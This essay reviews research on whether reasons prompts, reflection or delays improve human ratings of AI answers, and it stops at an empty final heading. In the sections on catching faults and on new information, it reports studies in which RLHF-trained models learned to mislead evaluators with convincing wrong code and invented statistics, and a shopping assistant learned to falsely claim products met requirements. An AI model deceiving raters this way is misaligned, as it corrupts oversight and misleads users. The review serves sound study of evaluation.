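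Wilson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the poster reasons. They counted each student's reasons for liking a poster and for disliking it, then divided the larger count by her total number of reasons, so four in favour and one against would score .80. For the paintings, students with more art training averaged .80 and the others .65. For the humorous posters, where art courses give no expertise, students with more art training averaged .71 and the others .73.

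Newell and Shanks describe a study by Mamede and colleagues (2010) in which doctors diagnosed complex cases either immediately or after working through a structured procedure. The procedure improved experienced doctors' accuracy by 50% but made novices less accurate than when they diagnosed immediately. Structured thought seems to help people who already know the relevant facts. The doctors were following a diagnostic procedure rather than explaining a preference, so the study extends the point about knowledge to another kind of reflection.

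However, expertise doesn't fully protect people from this harm. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the American college championship, in 1995 and again in 1996. Those who first analysed their reasons picked fewer winners than the rest. People can call themselves experts without knowing much, and the study had no novices for comparison, so it can't show whether knowledge reduced the harm. But the complaint about expert taste doesn't apply here, because the predictions could be checked against the results of the games.

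Revising a sports prediction can make it worse even when nobody asks for reasons. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown followed 150 people who forecast the scores of all 380 matches in the 2017/18 English Premier League season. When people revised a forecast before kick-off, the new one tended to be worse, and they usually changed the number of goals by too much. People chose when to revise, and they may have done so for the matches that were hardest to predict.

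Knowledge also affects how much a first reaction is worth. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, argues that most intuitions are learned, and that their quality depends on the feedback people had while learning them. Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is prompt and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. Jam provides a very kind environment, since people find out at once whether they like it. Someone who reads an AI model's account of how two medicines interact may never discover that it was wrong. Asking that person for reasons might still change their rating, but there is less reason to think the first rating was accurate.

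Ordinary users often ask AI assistants about subjects they don't know well, so they may be the raters most easily swayed by a prompt to list reasons. Their judgments without the prompt also deserve the least trust. A programmer who rates code in a familiar language is less likely to be swayed by the prompt and has better first impressions.

### How easily the quality goes into words

Listing reasons should do no harm when the thing being judged is simple. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones. Even with something complicated, a wrong reason does no harm if it agrees with how the person already feels. Someone who loves a painting and wrongly attributes this to its colours will go on loving it.

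Judging a unit conversion is much like judging a can opener. The answer is short and either right or wrong, so a rater who has to explain the rating will probably write down what actually decided it. Judging a condolence message is more like judging the Monet, because a rater may feel that one draft is kinder than another but be able to say only that it is shorter.

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the kind of task matters. They had people think about their reasons before an "intuitive" task and an "analytic" one, and compared the answers with an objective standard. Thinking about reasons made judgments worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytic one. Of all the studies of reasons prompts, this one does the most to explain why giving reasons made jam tasters' judgments worse, while having to quote evidence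 made workers' judgments of web pages more accurate. But it compares only two tasks, which may differ in more than how much analysis they need.

According to Hogarth, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond arranged tasks and ways of thinking along a line from intuitive to analytic, and predicted that people would judge best when their way of thinking matched the task. A study of experienced highway engineers judging the safety of roads supported this prediction. Hogarth adds that few studies have set out to compare intuition and analysis directly, so the evidence for the general rule is limited despite its popularity.

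Hogarth also observes that intuition and analysis go wrong in different ways. Suppose a shopper guesses from a full trolley that the bill will be about $100, and the till shows $2,376.53 because someone has misplaced a decimal point. The guess is inexact but close enough to expose the error. Analysis gives the right answer if every step is right, but can be wildly wrong if one step fails. Such slips become more likely as the task looks more complicated to the person doing it. A rater who reasons through a long AI answer might misread one sentence and mark down an excellent answer for a fault that isn't there.

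Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, asked people to judge how sound various analogies were. They similarly suggest that having to justify a judgment may push people towards irrelevant features when the relevant ones are inaccessible or hard to express. If so, the harm comes more from the difficulty of putting the relevant features into words than from reflection itself.

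In other experiments, reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) told people that they might have to explain how they reached their judgments. This changed neither their accuracy nor their strategies, but they were less confident when they had to give a justification. If that is typical of judgments with a right answer, a company that asks for rationales might see neither the harm Wilson feared nor the improvement it hoped for.

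A company can't check whether a reasons prompt is helping by asking raters how sure they feel. Wilson and colleagues found in several studies that analysing reasons did not make people less sure of their preferences. Wilson and LaFleur (1995) found that people who analysed their reasons for acting in a certain way became more confident that they would do it, while their predictions became less accurate.

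### What the prompt asks for, and how often

The harm seems to come from explaining a feeling, not from paying attention to it. Wilson and colleagues cite two 1986 studies, one by Millar and Tesser and one by Wilson and Dunn, as evidence that focusing on how you feel, without trying to say why, doesn't disrupt your attitudes in the same way. If anything, attention can make a feeling stronger. On this evidence, "How do you feel about this answer?" is a safer question than "Why do you like this answer?"

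Attending to feelings isn't always better than listing reasons, even if it is safer. If a user feels pleased because an AI assistant has flattered them, attending to the pleasure may only increase it. Wilson and colleagues say people would do well to examine some feelings, such as racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking. They think looking for the reasons behind these feelings could be useful because it weakens them. A prompt to list reasons might therefore reduce the effect of flattery, although it can weaken good taste in the same way.

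Asking people which features they relied on may also be less disruptive than asking them to justify a preference. Newell and Shanks describe work by Lagnado and colleagues (2006), in which people learned to predict an outcome from several clues and rated how much they had used each clue for each prediction. Their overall accuracy was the same as without these ratings. This contrasts with Wilson and Schooler's course study, where assessing every detail led to the worst choices. But Lagnado's participants were learning a task with correct answers and rated the clues after each prediction, whereas the students assessed each detail before settling on a course.

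A prompt's wording can supply a misleading reason. According to Wilson and colleagues, attitudes are more likely to shift when a reason against the person's first feeling is prominent. A rating form that says "for example, too long or too formal" makes two complaints prominent for every rater. Raters who would never have thought of length may start to count it against an answer, and their ratings will move in the same direction because they all read the same example.

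The students who listed reasons did so quickly, and Wilson and colleagues grant that a longer and deeper analysis might not have the same bad effects. They also mention an experiment by Wilson and Kraft in which people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. A professional rater who answers a reasons prompt before every rating might therefore never get used to it. However, four occasions are far fewer than the hundreds of answers such a rater may judge, and a rater who regularly learned which judgments had turned out badly would also have feedback that repetition alone doesn't provide.

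## Whether reflection helps people catch faults in AI answers

People can hardly be mistaken about whether they like a jam, but an AI answer can contain plain errors. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for help with a grandmother's birthday party. The answer lists $340 for the hall, $185 for food and $90 for flowers, but gives the total as $595 instead of $615. It also says that cooked rice is safe to leave out overnight, when doing so can cause food poisoning. It ends with a short poem that the user finds mawkish, though that is a matter of taste.

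### Three kinds of fault

The user can check the total because the three costs are on the screen. Many users can't check the claim about rice without help, since they can't discover that it is false by rereading it. Judging the poem is a matter of taste. Asking users to give reasons should affect each of these judgments differently.

| Kind of fault | Likely effect of a reasons prompt | Has anyone tested this? |
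|---|---|---|
| One the rater can check, such as a wrong sum | helps, if it makes the rater do the check | partly, with other kinds of prompt on AI advice and AI-written plans |
| One the rater can't check without help, such as a false claim about food safety | little improvement, and perhaps more confidence in a wrong rating | only indirectly, in studies of how people use AI explanations |
| A matter of taste, such as the tone of a poem | more weight on whatever is easy to put into words | yes for jams and posters, but not for AI answers |

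Whether a fault is of the first or second kind depends on the rater as well as the answer, since a professional cook would spot the mistake about rice at once.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that workers caught far fewer errors when a careful look wasn't enough to find them. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, both of which anyone can find by comparing the figure with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were on every screen. One figure was correct, but seeing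 why required knowing two ways to account for electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They missed more of the AI's errors than the other workers did, but also rejected fewer correct figures. The experiment did not test a reflection prompt, but a rating form that requires a reason only after a low score could have a similar effect, because raters could save themselves work by giving a high score. Requiring a reason after every score would avoid this.

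### Making people stop before they accept AI advice

The experiments that come closest to testing whether reflection helps people catch checkable faults use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision and make people think before they go on. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out another diagnosis. AI researchers usually use these functions to reduce over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

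*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and gave bad advice.

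Some people saw the advice immediately. Others had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it. The three obstacles had similar effects, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
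| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI on meals where the AI gave bad advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the obstacles probably also led people to reject some good advice.

A simple formula shows how the two effects can cancel out:

change in accuracy = q × d − (1 − q) × f

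In this experiment, the AI was wrong in 25% of cases. The obstacles raised accuracy by 19 percentage points in those cases but by only about 1 point overall, which implies that they lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. If the effects on right and wrong advice stayed the same but only one piece of advice in 20 were wrong, the obstacles would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points.

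The estimate of f is rough, and the true loss could be zero. Accuracy also counts missing an error and doubting a good answer as equally bad, though missing a dangerous error is usually worse. But the formula shows why a prompt that helps people find faults in a weak model's answers could do harm with a better model.

The obstacles reduced user satisfaction less than later accounts of the study might suggest. On five-point scales, people who faced an obstacle trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. They did find the system more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. The researchers see this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable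 people find it. However, people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to like it less, whether or not an obstacle helped them notice.

People will probably resist such features to some extent in any case. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. The features may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought chose the best replacement more often with an obstacle (11%) than without one (2%), while others showed no clear improvement (6% against 3%). Both groups got better at finding the ingredient to remove.

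### Asking about an AI's assumptions

None of those obstacles required people to say what they were thinking. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to asking people for their reasons, and used material more like the long answers that AI assistants now write. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, their 214 participants reviewed an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted a fault in the plan and carried it over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

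Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed in taking it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted fault.

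The group that considered assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = .008), but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either prompt worked better than no prompt.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It estimates accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt and 52% with no prompt. This reverses the order in the raw results, although Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent. The adjusted analysis also reverses the order of the tasks, so that people appear to do better on those with planted faults. The most likely explanation is that it counted right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. Correcting that error would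 make the analysis favour the assumptions prompt, but if there was no such error, the analysis shows that the prompt made people less accurate.

The prompts did not make the work noticeably more demanding overall. In interviews with 12 other people who tried each prompt separately, six preferred the assumptions prompt, four preferred the "what if" prompt and one preferred having no prompt. In the main experiment, people found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, but using both did not significantly reduce over-reliance. So a company can't choose a prompt just by asking raters which one they found helpful.

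In the interviews, one participant described skimming a draft and not knowing where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to one step and noticed that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source document. Other participants also returned to the source while answering both kinds of prompt, so the benefit may have come from rereading it as much as from reflection. The assumptions group had further help from an AI model, which wrote possible assumptions for them to choose from.

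### Time spent and accuracy

If reflection helps mainly by making people check answers more carefully, raters who take longer should be more accurate. Beck and colleagues examined this in several ways and got results that varied by method.

| What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|
| Each worker's total time and accuracy | almost no correlation (below .04) |
| The same, adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and version of the task | slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but rejected more correct figures |
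| Average time and accuracy for each emissions table, leaving out the two hardest | slightly lower accuracy on tables that took longer |
| Time spent on right and wrong judgments | no difference (55 seconds for each) |

The comparison between tables is weak evidence about whether taking longer helps, because a confusing table both takes more time and causes more mistakes. The adjusted comparison between workers is better evidence that time helps. But workers chose their own pace, and conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate, so a careless worker might not improve if told to slow down.

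The extra false alarms among slower workers are a reason to be cautious about prompts that say "think carefully". Beck and colleagues suggest that people who look at something for longer may start to see errors that aren't there, or may reject a figure because they are unsure. Telling raters to look closely could strengthen this tendency if they take it as a hint that there are errors to find.

Workers' attitudes towards AI mattered more than effort or money. Sceptical workers missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, while a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no consistent difference.

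Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about time because their experiment controlled it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering were especially likely to follow it when it was wrong. Without time pressure, this group relied on the AI no more than people who had to answer first. Swaroop and colleagues also cite studies in which people spent longer on difficult cases without becoming more accurate, and one in which extra time made people less likely to defer to the AI. This evidence suggests that companies should avoid rushing their raters, but may gain little by making unhurried raters wait.

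People can also make more mistakes without putting in less effort. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from small AI models, now long out of date, before and after the models were trained on human feedback (RLHF). Students checking computer programs spent slightly longer on each program written after the training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the share they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People judging answers about a long text used their full three minutes in both cases, but made more mistakes on the answers given after the training. Both groups did worse because the training had made wrong answers more convincing.

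### When the answer supplies the reasons

Thinking longer can fail to help people catch faults because the reasons that come to mind most easily are often the ones in the answer. Suppose the AI assistant had added that rice is safe overnight "because cooking kills the bacteria". Cooking does kill many bacteria, but some leave spores that survive and can grow later. A user who doesn't know this, and has to give reasons for a rating, might well write that the answer explains the science clearly, using the answer's mistake to justify the rating.

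One participant in the study by Wen and colleagues approved a wrong answer that cited statistics the AI model had made up. The participant explained that the answer's "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI-written arguments move people, even on subjects that nearly everyone knows enough to judge. The researchers chose a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions, and an AI model wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. People then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

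One question was where someone without a car could listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom". The argument against it was that people often share bedrooms, which is true but doesn't make privacy there unlikely.

| Arguments shown | Social questions, right answer | Social questions, wrong answer | General questions, right answer | General questions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
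| None | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| For the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Against the answer | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that the drop for right answers occurs because defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. Arguments against an answer lowered plausibility ratings for both right and wrong answers, with a larger drop for right answers.

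Every kind of argument therefore made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the social questions, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was about 1.8 points without arguments and about 1 point or less with any arguments, even a balanced pair. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two sets of participants may explain part of the change. But those differences can't easily explain why arguments for and against a wrong answer moved its ratings in opposite directions.

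Palta and colleagues did not ask anyone to reflect, but their results are a reason to doubt that a rater will do better just by considering more arguments, at least when an AI has written them all. Koriat and colleagues found that considering opposing reasons helped, but their participants had to think of the reasons themselves.

People's confidence can also grow while their answers stay the same. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer nine times. Their confidence in those nine cases averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a correct answer.

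Participants then tried the same questions again, using follow-up requests such as "Explain step by step" or asking why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because they had received more information or had seen ChatGPT repeat itself. Repetition by the same source is weak evidence, but a rating based on it could look like a considered judgment.

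An AI that argues for a falsehood can even get better ratings than one that argues against it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. People rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory. They had engaged with the subject at some length, but the conversation itself gave them no independent way to check what the AI told them.

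The closest evidence on matters of taste comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which 410 people labeled texts where the right label was open to interpretation, some with labels suggested by an AI model and some without. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, so their labels came to resemble the AI's. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Because the tasks were open to interpretation, their labels can't be called clearly wrong, but they had become a poorer guide to what people would have thought without the AI.

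The people in that study saw a label, not a rationale, and were not rating AI answers. Still, the same thing could happen if an AI assistant introduces its own poem as "warm and playful". A rater who has to give reasons may use those words and come to see the poem that way.

### Thinking with something to check against

A rater who can't judge a claim unaided needs information from outside the answer. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from an invented AI called Theta. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

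Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with incorrect ones. Explanations increased agreement with correct answers more than sources did, but only sources helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People also rated answers as better justified when they came with an explanation or sources, so these ratings were a poor guide to which of the two was useful.

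In the smaller study, participants gave a correct answer 11 times although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had looked at sources. One question depended on the size of the board in the game of Go, which ChatGPT got wrong. The participant first accepted its answer, then looked at the sources and corrected it. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

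An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations with search results as aids for 80 people checking facts. People relied too heavily on the AI when its explanation was wrong, and Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages. The gain from asking workers to quote web pages may have a similar cause, since quoting also made them go back to the text.

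People can sometimes catch a wrong answer they couldn't otherwise check because its explanation contradicts itself. A few of Theta's wrong answers had explanations like this, and people agreed with these answers less often than with wrong answers that had no explanation. A prompt such as "Do any two parts of this answer conflict?" might help raters find more of these contradictions, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

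Testing is a good way to check a computer program only if the tests cover the cases where it is likely to fail. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students could run the code and write their own tests. They usually wrote only a few simple ones, and after RLHF, wrong programs often passed them all. The training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, so the students were checking just what the model had learned to get right. Harder tests written by someone else would probably have helped more than extra time.

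Checklists can also fail if raters don't understand the items or don't apply them. The workers who checked emissions figures had the rules in front of them and still missed 69% of the errors that broke a rule. Because everyone saw the rules, the experiment can't show how many more errors people would have missed without them. It also didn't require workers to go through the rules one at a time.

The most promising prompts for the birthday answer would ask the user to do something specific. "Add up the three costs" would probably expose the wrong total, and "Find official advice on storing cooked rice" would give the user a way to catch the dangerous claim. No source can settle whether the poem is mawkish, so asking for reasons in that case carries the risk seen with the posters and has less potential benefit.

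None of these experiments separates the value of reflection from the value of the evidence. To separate them, researchers would have to take AI answers with known faults and ask one group of raters to write reasons, give a second group a source, do both for a third and neither for a fourth. If raters with only the source did as well as those with both, raters' time would be better spent checking answers than writing reasons.

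## Whether waiting before judging has its own effect

An instruction to wait is the easiest reflection prompt to follow, because the rater doesn't have to write or check anything. But the effect of waiting is hard to study, because several other things that happen during the wait can change a rating.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to accept a job offer. The answer praises the person's ambition and recommends accepting. The person rates it 6 out of 7, but two days later gives it a 4. A delay can do at least four things that would explain the drop:

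- It lets a first reaction fade. The praise was pleasant to read, and the pleasure has worn off.
- It lets memory fade. The person has forgotten a useful paragraph about pensions.
- It allows more thought. On the train, the person realised that the answer had ignored the longer commute.
- It brings new information. The contract arrived, and the salary is lower than the answer assumed.

Only the fading of a first reaction and the extra thought are effects of reflection, because in those cases the person judges the same answer on the same facts. Forgetting and new information both change the facts the person has. If new information explains most of the change in judgment, a company could give raters that information at once instead of making them wait, but raters would still need the wait if a first reaction has to fade.

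### Thinking about something else

The strongest claim for waiting is that people make better choices after thinking about something else for a while. *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006) bases this claim on unconscious thought theory, which holds that people can keep working through a problem while their attention is elsewhere. According to the theory, conscious thought is precise but can handle only a few facts at once and gives some of them too much weight, while unconscious thought is less precise but copes better with many facts. The theory therefore implies that people should think carefully about a simple purchase, such as oven mitts, but turn their attention to something else before choosing a complex one, such as a car.

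In their best-known experiment, people read about four invented cars. Three-quarters of the best car's attributes were good, compared with half for two of the others and a quarter for the worst. Some people learned four facts about each car and others learned 12. Everyone then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards.

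People who had thought about the choice generally chose well when given four facts per car, but badly when given 12. With 12 facts, 60% of the distracted group chose the best car, compared with 25% of the group that had thought about it, according to the MIT Press Reader's extract from Newell and Shanks's book.

Dijksterhuis and colleagues also surveyed shoppers. At IKEA, where people mostly buy complex products, those who had thought less about a purchase were more satisfied with it a few weeks later. At a department store selling simpler goods, those who had thought more were more satisfied. But the survey included only 27 shoppers from each store, and they had decided for themselves how much to think. The IKEA shoppers who thought more may have done so because they already had doubts about the product.

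Newell and Shanks object that the experimenters decided which car was best by counting good attributes, so cupholders could matter as much as fuel economy. A person who cared mainly about fuel economy might have had a good reason to choose a "worse" car. In later studies, including one of their own, researchers asked people how important each attribute was to them. Most people chose the option that was best according to their own answers, whether they had thought about it, been distracted or chosen immediately.

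People in the thinking group also had to work from memory, which raters of AI answers rarely have to do.

The groups were also small, with 18 to 22 people in each. For two groups of 20, the 95% confidence interval around a gap of 35 percentage points runs from about 6 to 64 points. The 25% score is surprisingly poor for four minutes of thought, since people would get the same score by picking one of the four cars at random.

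### The large replication

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested the claim with 399 students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis and colleagues had worked. They used the conditions that the theory's supporters had identified as most favourable to it. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments, with 12 facts about each option. Students thought about the options before one choice and spent three minutes on a word-search puzzle before the other.

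The students chose the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzle and 58.2% of the time after thinking. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points in favour of thinking to 11 in favour of distraction. This is consistent with a small benefit from distraction, but not with one of 35 points. Distracted students did about as well as in 2006, while the thinkers did much better, so the original gap may have arisen more because the 2006 thinkers did unusually badly than because unconscious thought helped.

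Nieuwenstein and colleagues also found that their data favoured no effect over an effect like those in earlier successful studies, by a ratio of 7.83 to 1. This ratio would be lower if the theory predicted a smaller effect.

The researchers then combined 61 results from this and earlier experiments. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured thinking and 45 showed no significant difference. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from the smaller studies. Correcting for results that probably went unpublished reduced the average to 0.018, which is close to zero. Acker's *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* had already found little evidence for an advantage across 17 experiments.

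The replication also suggests that extra minutes of thought add little. Students who could stop thinking whenever they liked took an average of 23 seconds, and 56.9% of them chose the best option, compared with 59.4% of those who had to think for three minutes. The difference was not significant. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people make up their minds while reading about the options, then just remember their choice or look for reasons to support it.

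If people judge AI answers in the same way, a wait of a few minutes will rarely change their ratings. However, the replication found that distraction was no better than deliberate thought during a three-minute delay. It had no group that chose immediately, so it didn't test whether waiting itself has an effect. It also doesn't show what happens over two days, when a strong first reaction has more time to fade.

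### Rating AI answers again two days later

The most relevant evidence on longer delays comes from Gebreegziabher and colleagues. Over two weeks, their browser extension, BITE, asked eight people to rate conversations with AI models on five-point scales, and to rate them again after a related email. The conversations covered nine topics, such as travel and homework.

BITE recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart. The table shows how many ratings changed. A higher harmfulness rating means a worse verdict.

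| Quality | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | Asymmetry index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.33 | above .1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.60 | .045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −1.00 | .068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.74 | above .1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +1.00 | .083 |

The asymmetry index measures how far the changes went in one direction:

index = (number that rose − number that fell) / (number that rose + number that fell)

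Trust rose in 8 conversations and fell in 32, so its index is (8 − 32) / (8 + 32) = −0.60. An index of −1 means that every change was downward, and 0 means that rises and falls were equally common. The index leaves out the 31 conversations in which trust stayed the same, and it counts a one-point fall the same as a four-point fall. The average change in trust was −0.38 points, a noticeable but not large drop.

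Clarity fell 29 times and never rose, yet the change was not statistically significant. If those 29 changes had been independent, the chance of their all going the same way would have been less than one in 100 million. The researchers probably averaged each person's ratings before running the test, which would explain the high p-values. A common version of the test gives a p-value of .068 when only four people's averages change, all in the same direction.

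Averaging in this way would be sensible, because one sceptical participant could account for many of the falls in trust. But it would also mean that the finding about trust is based on at most eight people, not 71 independent conversations. With five qualities tested, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 could be as high as 23% even if none of them had changed. So the drop in trust justifies little more than running a larger study.

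### Why the BITE study can't isolate waiting

Even if the drop in trust is real, the study can't show that waiting caused it, because participants had used and checked answers in the meantime. One participant explained a higher second rating by having had "more time to sit with it", but had also consulted several research papers since the first rating. The phrase could mean extra thought, new information or both.

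The follow-up showed the person the original conversation again, along with a summary of their related activity. It also included a question about whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have suggested that they should.

High first ratings also have more room to fall than to rise. Suppose someone rates an answer 5 out of 5, and two days later their opinion is equally likely to have improved or worsened slightly. The rating can fall to 4 but can't rise above 5. This could explain why clarity ratings never rose and harmfulness ratings never fell, if most answers started near the best end of the scale.

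Taking part in the study may also have made people stricter, because the repeated ratings and daily diary prompted them to reflect. One participant said the questions made them notice how readily the AI model agreed, and decided not to take its praise too seriously.

Standards can also change over longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that verdicts on unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers, became steadily harsher from 2023 to 2024. The same raters became harsher over time, so the arrival of fussier people doesn't fully explain the change. Absolute judgments changed more than comparisons between models. Two days is probably too short for standards to change much, but a follow-up after several months would need some unchanged answers for comparison.

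The most serious gap is that nobody in the BITE study waited and then rated a conversation again without a follow-up event. Some ratings change even without one. When people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons after three days, about a third of their choices no longer favored the same answer. Judgments were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers twice, with a substantial delay in between. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, and overall similarity ratings changed by an average of 0.33 points, so about two-thirds of them stayed the same.

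In the BITE study, 56% of trust ratings changed. Some of those changes would presumably have happened without any email or new information, but we can't tell how many from these other studies, because they asked different questions. Judging whether two texts are alike probably depends less on mood than judging whether to trust one.

### New information without the wait

New information can change a rating without a long delay. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given at the end of a conversation with ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome. In one test, an AI shopping assistant helped a customer choose a product. If the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, for example, the outcome showed whether the one they bought had it.

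Training the assistant on ratings given before the outcome made customers more satisfied at the time but left them with worse purchases. The assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training on ratings given after the outcome improved both satisfaction and purchases, and the assistant said that no television met the 8K requirement.

In these experiments, another AI model played the customer and gave the ratings, so the results can't show how people's judgments change over time. Liang and colleagues also report that people in an online study were more satisfied and got better results with the assistant trained on outcomes. The benefit came from knowing how the purchase had turned out, and a simulation could provide that knowledge without days of waiting.

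### Waiting for an answer to appear

Waiting for an AI answer is different from waiting before judging one, because people can't reflect on an answer they haven't seen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied the wait for an answer on compar:IA, the French comparison website. From March 2026, when someone asked a question that a model had already answered, the site sometimes showed a stored copy of that answer. The stored copies typically appeared in 0.3 seconds, while new answers to the same questions appeared gradually over about 4.3 seconds.

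The same text won 57% of votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost at once, excluding ties. People were also more likely to call the faster version superficial or incorrect. The site's designers had expected any advantage to go to faster answers.

Extra time did not help answers that were already appearing gradually. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. But doubling the wait lowered the share of people who asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from 23.1%.

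A laboratory experiment, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), found that people rated answers most useful after a nine-second wait. Chen and colleagues also report that participants considered answers less thoughtful after a two-second wait than after nine or 20 seconds. Participants may have taken the longer delay as a sign that the model was working harder.

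People on compar:IA may likewise take text that appears gradually as a sign of effort. But Chen and colleagues point out that gradual text may also be easier to follow. If so, part of its advantage could come from closer reading, which is more like reflection. Their data can't separate these explanations, so the result doesn't show that people would judge an answer differently if they read it in full and then waited.

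### Separating delay from new information

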